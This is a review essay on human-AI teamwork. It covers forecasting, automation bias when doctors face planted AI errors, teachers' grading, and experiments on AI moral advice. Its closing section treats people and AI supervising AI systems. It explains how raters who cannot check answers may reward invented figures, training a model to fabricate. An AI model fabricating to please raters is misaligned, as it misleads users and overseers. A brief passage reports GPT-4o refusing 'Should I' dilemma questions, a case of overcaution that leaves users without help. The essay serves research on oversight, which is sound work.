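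These striking differences are a weak basis for policy. Two of the groups had only nine people each. Since participants worked in threes, nine people could come from as few as three teams, and teammates who discuss a question are likely to make similar mistakes. Ming also sorted people into the groups afterwards, so those who reasoned back and forth may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives, three traits that were also associated with better forecasts among people who had no AI.

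The score of 10.4 for people who mostly copied is also puzzling, because even the weakest of the four models scored 7.1, and copying it faithfully should have given a better average than theirs. These people must have altered many of the forecasts, answered unusually hard questions or received different answers than the models gave when Ming tested them alone.

A fairer test of access to AI averages everyone who had a model, regardless of how they were sorted. Their average score was about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 of people without one and far worse than the models' 5.5. If these results held, an organisation that gave its forecasters a model and let them use it as they liked could expect little improvement, while one that used the model's forecasts directly would do much better. Ming plans to run a larger trial, register the categories in advance and, where possible, assign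 people to a way of working.

Ming gave another 30 people a model that gave them questions instead of answers. Nine of them (30 per cent) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21 per cent of those with ordinary models. In groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. Those nine scored 4.2. People who would probably have copied an answer had none to copy, and scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Participants disliked the model, rating their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10, so an organisation might struggle to get its forecasters to use one like it.

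## Testing whether people catch the AI's mistakes

In most of the trials of advice, doctors scored higher with a model's help than without it. But a hospital that employs a doctor to check an AI system needs to know what share of the AI's errors she corrects. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose an AI system gets 20 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong. A doctor who corrects 18 of them and leaves everything else alone is right 99.8 per cent of the time, and one who corrects only 2 is right 98.2 per cent of the time. The first doctor corrects nine times as many errors, but an audit of 100 cases would contain only about two AI errors, which might be too few to show the difference.

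Researchers test whether people catch an AI's mistakes by deliberately making some of its suggestions wrong, so they know where the errors are and have enough of them to count. They also need to include correct suggestions, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject all the good advice.

A trial can compare people's accuracy after wrong advice with their accuracy after correct advice or with no advice. Suppose a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time alone, 85 per cent with correct advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. Her score is 25 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice, but 15 of those points come from missing the help that correct advice gives. The 10-point fall below her unaided score is the better sign of automation bias, because only that fall shows that the advice led her away from answers she would have got right.

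Researchers can plant an error only if they know the right answer. For example, they could give a judge a risk score calculated from another defendant's record and see whether she notices. But people disagree about how many needless bail orders are acceptable to prevent one wrong release, so researchers couldn't plant an error in that ratio.

### Wrong suggestions in medical cases

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions and ordinary medical resources. Half the doctors had access to the model's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the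 suggestions on three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerves and muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a different and usually fatal disease, and it cited an electrical muscle test that was not in her file. A doctor could have caught the error by looking for the test. Checking is often harder. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

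| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's cases had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group's first choice was correct in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so some of those doctors never saw the error. If the doctors who didn't consult it did as well as those with unaltered suggestions, the doctors who read a wrong suggestion were right only about half the time. This estimate is rough, but it is more useful to a hospital than the second group's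 average of 76 per cent.

Bihorac points out that the trial cannot show how much the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the course. In a preprint listed in the commentary *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, Puppart and Aru found that a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

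An older experiment did include that comparison. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician was meant to judge two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

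| Predictions shown | Change from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

Without heatmaps, the biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the ordinary ones did good. Clinicians would therefore do worse with an AI system than without one if it made biased predictions for more than about a fifth of patients. The heatmaps may have reduced the harm slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is common in old age but has nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit from this clue, a clinician had to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age.

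Plain-language explanations are easier to read, but that can make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool for skin conditions. Explanations from a language model improved the public's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Doctors did not show this pattern, perhaps because they knew enough to judge the explanations.

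Expertise helps, but it is not reliable protection. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct rating, suggestion right | Correct rating, suggestion wrong |
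|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, because the comparison is with cases where the AI was right. Even so, the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that a person may be worth including if she catches a few rare but terrible errors. That would require people to be more alert when more is at stake. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a study in which junior clinicians looked for false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o. They found 15.8 per cent of the false statements, and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Senior doctors might do better, but the result is evidence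 against assuming that people miss mainly unimportant errors.

### When the AI gets worse over time

An AI system that has worked well for months can fail because of a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on, and the person overseeing it is supposed to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising doctors would notice. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with suggestions they thought came from an AI system that was 96 per cent accurate. In fact, the researchers had set the suggestions to be right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent.

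Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants avoided 58 per cent of its errors. Anyone who realised this could have scored 100 per cent by reversing every suggestion. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

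Half of the participants answered once before they saw each of the AI's suggestions. These first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers participants gave after seeing the suggestions. So people were abandoning correct answers, which is much stronger evidence of automation bias than a low score alone.

A real system would rarely decline this steadily or fail this completely. A doctor with a patient in front of her would have other evidence, but less time. Schlicker and colleagues found no sign that experience affected the results.

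Doctors might notice a failing system sooner if they could see what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which doctors received this feedback. In the first, 105 doctors recruited online decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and after each decision they saw whether the patient recovered. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label.

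The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct answer for both was 50. Their treatment choices had made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65 per cent of the first group would recover and 48 per cent of the second, because more of the first group got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, the doctors had to compare the two groups using only the patients who got the drug.

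In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still treated 78 per cent of one group and 37 per cent of the other, and rated the drug at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. This result is harder to justify because recovery rates no longer differed between the labels.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a classification can be sensible when you know nothing else about a disease, and they hadn't told the doctors whether anyone had tested this classification. No doctors saw the same labels from a human source, so the experiments don't show that people trust AI labels more than human ones. They suggest that the feedback Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments may not be enough unless someone also compares the right outcomes.

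### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for designs that make people think about a case instead of just accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI, and Bihorac cites a 2026 review by the physician W. Michael Brode that recommends forming an assessment first. Some people do this without being asked. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants overseeing an AI grader began by marking every test themselves and comparing the results, which is thorough but saves no work.

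In the heart-sound trial, having participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion did not improve their accuracy. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time after seeing the suggestion, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the suggestion first. Scores varied so much within each group that this gap could be due to chance (from the published spread, I calculate an interval of roughly −2 to 27 points).

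The safer conclusion is that answering first did not help. Similarly, in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

The two sets of results may differ because people over-rely on AI for different reasons. If a person accepts a suggestion because she hasn't thought about the case, making her think should help. But if she has thought about it and believes the AI is better than she is, she will just abandon her first answer when the AI disagrees. Suppose a doctor classifies 75 of 100 heart sounds correctly, the AI classifies 96 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 27 recordings, and the AI will be right on 24 of those. A doctor who believes the 96 per cent figure is therefore sensible to accept the AI's answer when they disagree.

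Participants' confidence fits this explanation. Those who answered first became less sure of their first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The radiologists in the knee MRI study also answered first, but they stuck to their answers too much, so answering first can lead people to trust their own judgment either too little or too much.

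Counting how often people's first answers differed from the AI's would still have been useful. When the AI in the example is always wrong, the doctor disagrees with it whenever she is right, so disagreements rise from 27 to 75 per hundred cases. A doctor who takes one case at a time may miss this increase, but a simple program that compared her answers with the AI's would detect it.

### Needless and uneven correction

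People also change answers that the AI got right. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right about nine recordings in ten, but participants scored only 81 per cent. This means they rejected about 10 per cent of its correct suggestions if they never caught its one error, and about 21 per cent if they always caught it. Later in the trial, the same participants accepted too many wrong suggestions. Judges, who frequently override risk scores, often reject good advice too.

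How well people correct a mistake can also depend on the direction of the error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The study randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system. It then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points out.

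| Existing mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. After adjustment for differences between teachers, their final marks were 0.30 points (22 per cent) further from the fair mark. For lenient marks, the believed source made no significant difference. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too general. Averaged over both kinds of error, the distance from the fair mark was about 1.7 points whether or not teachers thought the marks came from an AI, so a school that looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

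It matters to students whether a wrong mark is too low or too high, because a low one can keep someone off a course, while a high one may put an unprepared student on it. Many teachers commented that AI cannot take account of illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life, yet as a group they were more willing to accept its harsh marks than its generous ones.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw the harsh AI as competent and responsible. The evidence is weak, because they asked about these perceptions only after teachers had given their marks, and teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios. The effect appeared stronger among younger teachers and those with more education or confidence in technology, but these differences were uncertain. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, with the correct answers already identified. Ordinary essays leave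 more room for disagreement, which could make teachers more deferential or more independent.

### Loss of skill

A person can correct an AI's error only if she can recognise it. Suppose a radiologist working alone would be right about 40 of every 100 cases the AI gets wrong, and she keeps her answer in 60 per cent of those 40 when the AI disagrees. She then corrects 24 errors. If years of relying on the AI mean she would be right about only 30 of the 100 cases on her own, she will correct 18, even though she is no more deferential. A trial that plants errors in the AI's output would detect this decline, but researchers would also have to test her without the AI to tell whether she had lost skill or become more deferential.

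The best-known warning that clinicians may lose skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study of endoscopists at several centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to its results. The heart-sound trial was too short to settle whether exposure to AI reduces skill. Over 40 recordings, participants lost confidence in their unaided answers but did not become less accurate.

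Later evidence concerns people who are still learning. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues, who randomly assigned 496 Chinese medical students to different kinds of AI help and analysed the results of 389. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students attempted one difficult case:

| Earlier help | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| AI that asked for their reasoning and gave no answers | 24.6% |
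| AI that gave answers on request | 14.4% |
| No AI | 9% |

Students who could ask the AI for answers did worse than those it required to reason, but no worse than those who worked alone. This counts against the idea that access to AI answers necessarily leaves learners less skilled than working alone would. But this is only one case, and the analysis is missing more than a fifth of the students. Students who never acquire a skill also differ from experienced doctors who stop practising one.

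Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time. If so, a hospital could have a reason to require it, even though it did not help people catch errors in the team's trial. To find out whether it preserves skill, researchers would need to follow doctors through months of ordinary work and regularly give them cases without AI.

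## AI advice on moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas such as whether to break a promise for money have no agreed right answer to score people against, so most experiments on AI moral advice measure whether people agree with the advice or change their minds because of it. Neither result shows that people judge better with AI, because they can also agree with bad advice or be persuaded by it.

### Whether people agree with AI

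In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written by either humans or language models. Participants guessed who had written each one and rated how much they agreed with it. They identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time.

Overall, participants did not prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they favoured the models'. But they agreed less with justifications they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had. Typos, length and first-person pronouns influenced both their guesses about authorship and their agreement. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of moral quality, since typos don't affect whether an argument is sound.

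The same problem affects an earlier test by Aharoni and colleagues, in which people compared ten pairs of answers, each with one from GPT-4 and one from a university undergraduate. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the apparent superiority of the AI's answers to their style. According to The Psychologist, about 80 per cent of participants identified the AI's text more than half the time once they knew AI was involved. If each person judged all ten pairs, about 38 per cent would have done that well by guessing.

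Undergraduates are also a low standard for comparison. A 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues compared a language model's advice with a moral expert's, and people still rated the model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct. This is better evidence that people like AI advice, but if style affects their ratings, the result doesn't show that the model judged better than the expert.

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which over 2,600 participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it favoured the best total outcome. Despite this distrust, people often follow bad advice from AI.

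### Whether advice changes minds

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and asked about the trolley problem. In one version, switching a runaway trolley to another track kills one person instead of five. In the other, someone can save the five only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path.

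Most people accept switching the trolley but not pushing the stranger off the bridge. In the bridge version, the advice reversed the majority's judgment, even when people knew it came from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But these hypothetical judgments also depended on which advice they had read, so at least some participants must have been mistaken.

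The analysis included only 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the rest could not correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. People who paid little attention to the advice were probably more likely to fail this check, so the effect on ordinary users could be smaller.

Later models can also give different answers when the question changes slightly. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o endorsed the sacrifice in the trolley problem 99 per cent of the time when asked whether it was morally permissible, but rarely when the question began "Should I", because that wording triggered safety refusals. An act can be permissible without being advisable, but a user might not notice the difference between the two questions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models also favour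 inaction and tend to answer "no" more often than "yes".

In the dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) tested the influence of advice in four studies. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly German students, considered nine dilemmas. Some received no advice, and the rest received advice with reasons, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert. The advice was either utilitarian, favouring the best outcome, or deontological, favouring a moral rule even if the outcome would be worse.

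Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75 per cent when attributed to an AI and by 78 per cent when attributed to a human. For a typical participant and dilemma, the AI's advice raised the chance of that choice from about 42 to 56 per cent. Utilitarian advice had no detectable effect. Overall, participants' choices matched the AI's advice about 55 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of advice were equally common, participants who ignored it would have matched it about half the time, so the advice probably did not change most choices.

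The other three studies tested the result in different situations:

- **Everyday conflicts:** both altruistic and selfish advice changed people's choices, but they followed altruistic advice more often.
- **Two advisers at once:** people mostly followed an AI and a human who agreed. When the two disagreed, neither had a consistent advantage.
- **Advice after a first decision:** people were much less likely to keep their decision if the advice opposed it. Those who had made a selfish or utilitarian choice were the most likely to switch.

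Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice in any of the four studies. In the last one, however, he did not check whether participants had noticed who was advising them. Krügel and colleagues did check and found a similar result, which is stronger evidence that labeling advice as AI or human matters little. Wolff's account of how advice affects people's experience is less reliable. He writes in his summary that advice made the hardest choices feel easier, but his regression shows the opposite.

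Military experiments have found similar effects. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either system. If one system makes cadets more likely to attack and the other makes them less likely to attack in the same cases, at most one can be improving their decisions overall.

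Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave the same people one piece of advice and then the opposite. For three months, 62 American cadets worked on command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million.

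The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again, with 16 returning to their original answer. The robot and human advisers were about equally influential, but with only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because the researchers kept asking.

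### Why people follow the advice

It matters whether people change their minds because the adviser's reasons convince them or because they defer to its verdict. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate these explanations using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

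In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice attributed to either GPT-4o or a philosopher. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but both were equally persuasive. In the second, 490 people first tried out an AI adviser that gave either sensible or absurd answers. For example, the absurd version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then received sensible advice on one of the dilemmas. The published estimates imply these average changes, with positive numbers meaning more altruistic answers:

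| Adviser's earlier answers | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | +6 | −18 |
| Absurd | +11 | −18 |

People rated the adviser with a record of absurd advice as much less trustworthy, but it did not influence them significantly less. A bad record therefore may not stop people from following an AI's next piece of moral advice if that advice looks reasonable.

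Selfish advice had the larger effect in this study, whereas Wolff found that people followed altruistic advice more often. Participants' starting points may explain part of the difference. In a later study by Landes and colleagues, people began about 25 points to the altruistic side of the scale's midpoint, which left them three times as much room to move towards selfishness as towards altruism. If that is the reason, the studies do not show that advice generally pulls people towards socially approved answers.

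In the third study, an AI recommended the selfish option to 663 people and gave good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops are sentient and would feel unappreciated at the lower price. A recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. One with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging from the two groups' combined average, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Ridiculous reasons moved answers 7 points away from selfishness.

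Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough. *Justification optional*, a 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues with 1,269 participants, also found that people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them. This was true of human advisers too, so the problem is not specific to AI. But the evidence for deference is not conclusive, because the case for an extra $100 is obvious and a bare recommendation may have prompted people to think of it for themselves. A better test would use dilemmas where few people would think of the adviser's reason unaided.

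People may also follow advice because they want to escape a hard choice. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) had participants choose between a donation that would buy one child a mosquito net and another that would give seven children vitamin A supplements. Participants could also delegate the choice. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, they did so significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was a person.

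Participants also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people inflate their view of the AI to justify handing over responsibility. If so, asking staff whether they trust an AI with moral decisions may partly measure how much they want to avoid those decisions.

### Discussing a dilemma with an AI teammate

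An AI can also take part in a discussion without giving a verdict. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) asked 217 students whether a self-driving car should be programmed to protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians while sacrificing the passenger, or choose at random. Each student answered alone, discussed the question for ten minutes in a group of three, and answered again.

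Some groups had three students, while others had two students and a GPT-5 agent posing as a person. The agent was either supportive and encouraged agreement, or contrarian and questioned the others' assumptions. Only about a quarter of the students working with an AI realized it.

The researchers classified students' claims by whether they included a reason or a qualification, such as "in some cases". They also measured how far the moral themes drifted during the discussion:

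| Group | Claims with a reason or qualification | Drift between themes |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 76% | 6.5 |
| With contrarian AI | 77% | 4.7 |
| With supportive AI | 86% | 4.2 |

The supportive AI clearly improved the form of students' arguments, but the measure of form does not assess whether their reasons were good. For example, "The car should save the passenger because she paid for it" counts as a claim with a reason. Lower drift could mean that students considered the important questions more carefully, or that they settled on an answer too soon.

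About a fifth of the students changed their choice after the discussion, with no reliable difference between the groups. Neither AI reliably increased the complexity of the students' written justifications, which the researchers measured by the variety of moral concerns and how different those concerns were. So the experiment shows that students argued differently, but not that they reached better judgments. It also had no group with a supportive human teammate, so the benefit may come from encouragement rather than anything specific to AI.

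### Whether judgment improves

None of these experiments shows that people make better moral judgments with AI, so none shows complementarity on a moral question. Most measured how much people's judgments changed, but not whether they improved. The student discussions came closest to measuring quality, but the researchers did not score the AI's judgments on their own.

Studies could measure improvement by some of the standards described earlier, such as consistency, noticing relevant considerations, and keeping a judgment after reflection. To test consistency, researchers could give people two versions of a case that differ only in a detail they consider irrelevant. Suppose people judge both versions alike 70 per cent of the time without AI, the AI does so 80 per cent of the time, and people with AI do so 90 per cent of the time. The team would then be more consistent than either alone. But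 it could be consistently wrong, so researchers would need other measures too.

To test whether AI advice helps people reflect, researchers could randomly give some people advice, later show everyone the strongest arguments on each side, and ask for a final judgment a few weeks after that. If people who received advice were more likely to keep their original judgment, the advice might have helped them reach a view they could defend. It might also have made them stubborn, so researchers should check whether participants can explain the best argument against their own view.

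Clinical ethics would be a useful setting for such a study. Hospital ethics consultants advise doctors and families on disputes such as whether to continue life support. Researchers could give the same cases to consultants alone, a language model alone and consultants using the model, then ask a panel to score the answers on which relevant considerations they included. Because style influences how people rate moral arguments, the researchers should rewrite all the answers in a common format before the panel sees them. The scores would still depend on who sat on the panel.

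### Predicting what a patient would want

One kind of value-laden medical decision does have an answer that researchers can check. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative what he would have wanted, and some ethicists have proposed that an AI could help predict this. To test the idea, researchers could ask people who can still communicate which treatments they would accept in various situations, and compare their answers with a relative's predictions and the AI's. Here is an invented result for 100 patients:

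| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Relative right** | 55 | 15 |
| **Relative wrong** | 17 | 13 |

The relatives are right about 70 patients and the AI about 72, but someone who always knew which to believe would be right about 87. A relative may remember a conversation that the AI has no record of, while the AI may detect a pattern that the relative is too upset to consider. However, the trials of medical advice give reason to doubt that relatives could tell when to believe the AI.

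An accurate prediction would not settle who should decide, because a patient might want his daughter to choose for him even if an AI would predict his wishes more accurately. He might also object if the AI based its prediction on what people of his age and religion usually want. A healthy person's wishes about life support may also change once he is ill. A study could measure this by asking patients again after their health changes, but not for those who never regain the ability to answer.

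### Proposals for an artificial moral adviser

The philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an AI adviser that applies the user's own values. In the earlier example of a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeds, the patient would decide how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, and the adviser would supply the risk of each and do the arithmetic.

An adviser that applies the user's own values avoids having the AI's makers choose everyone's values, but it has to learn what the user values. Krügel and colleagues found that people can adopt a chatbot's position and believe that they would have held it anyway. Asking about the user's values before offering opinions would therefore reduce the risk that the adviser applies its own. The adviser would also help a cruel user act on cruel values unless its makers set limits, and with those limits it would no longer apply only the user's values.

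Lara and Deckers propose an AI that questions people as Socrates did instead of giving them answers. It might ask the laptop's owner whether a promise to a stranger would matter as much as one to an uncle, or whether he would accept a buyer treating him the same way. The user has to reach his own conclusion, but the AI still influences him by choosing what to ask.

One objection to AI advisers concerns moral deference, or accepting a moral view because someone else holds it. Many philosophers find something wrong with believing that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend says so, even if the friend is right. As Landes and colleagues summarise the debate, critics argue that deference limits moral growth, is inauthentic, and deprives the community of the person's own contribution. These objections also apply to human advisers, but some critics think deferring to language models is worse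 because the models have no commitment to the truth.

Defenders of AI advice who care mainly about outcomes can reply that if an adviser is more reliable than the user, following it will lead to fewer wrongs. To someone a bad decision would harm, this may matter more than the user's moral growth. But the reply depends on evidence that the adviser is more reliable, which studies of agreement and influence do not provide.

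Landes and colleagues instead defend AI advice by arguing that people can take it without deferring. If a user evaluates an AI's reasons and finds them convincing, it doesn't matter whether the AI cares about the truth, since even a dishonest person can make a good argument. This is a good reply in principle, but their own results suggest that many people check only whether the advice looks reasonable. The Socratic proposal has an advantage here because a user who receives only questions has no verdict to defer to.

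Another objection, raised by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is that people who rely on AI for moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. Defenders of AI advice can point out that people have always sought moral advice from friends, books and sermons, and that good advice can teach. The effect on people's skill probably depends on how the AI is designed. In the experiment with Chinese medical students, those whose AI had asked for their reasoning later diagnosed a difficult case correctly more often than those who had worked without AI. Moral questions may be different, however. People in Ming's forecasting study also disliked a model that only asked questions.

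The experiments on moral advice do not show whether AI erodes moral skill. Most involved a single session. The cadets in the robot study worked with their adviser for three months, but Tossell and colleagues did not compare the cadets' unaided moral judgment before and after. To find out, researchers would need to make that comparison in groups that use different kinds of adviser and in a group that uses none.

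## People and AI checking the work of AI systems

AI developers depend on human judgement to train and test their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Developers also ask people to look for dangerous or dishonest outputs. Both jobs get harder as models write longer and more technical answers.

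Suppose a rater has five minutes to compare two summaries of a 200-page report. One includes an invented figure, and the other includes a note that the report gives none. If she can't check the report, she may prefer the first because it sounds more informative. Random mistakes by different raters partly cancel out, but if most raters prefer the invented figure, the developer will train the model to invent figures.

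Amplified oversight is the use of AI to help people supervise AI, including systems that outperform them. The helper might criticise an answer, find evidence about it or split the question into easier parts. Many researchers call this scalable oversight, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) avoids that term because it can also mean checking a larger number of outputs. A developer that already has an AI grader needs complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together do better than either alone. According to Jain and colleagues, an earlier system called CriticGPT outperformed individual people at finding flaws, but people who used it did no better than it did alone.

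### A fact-checking team that beat both its members

Jain and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini models had given to users. Skilled raters had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times, each time splitting it into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations and giving a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences, with five or six ratings for each.

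When the AI's confidence was above 62 per cent, the team kept its verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority vote of the human raters, which decided 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the total. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people were right 71.3 per cent of the time, so using the human ratings raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

| Ratings used | Accuracy |
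|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people deciding uncertain cases after seeing its evidence | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues showed nine groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work to find out what kind of help to give. Search results and quotations worked best, raising individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on uncertain sentences where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, raters scored 64.0 per cent with this evidence and 61.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

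Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at about 85 per cent. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters with no help. A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, so a rater who sees only the quotation may still draw the right one.

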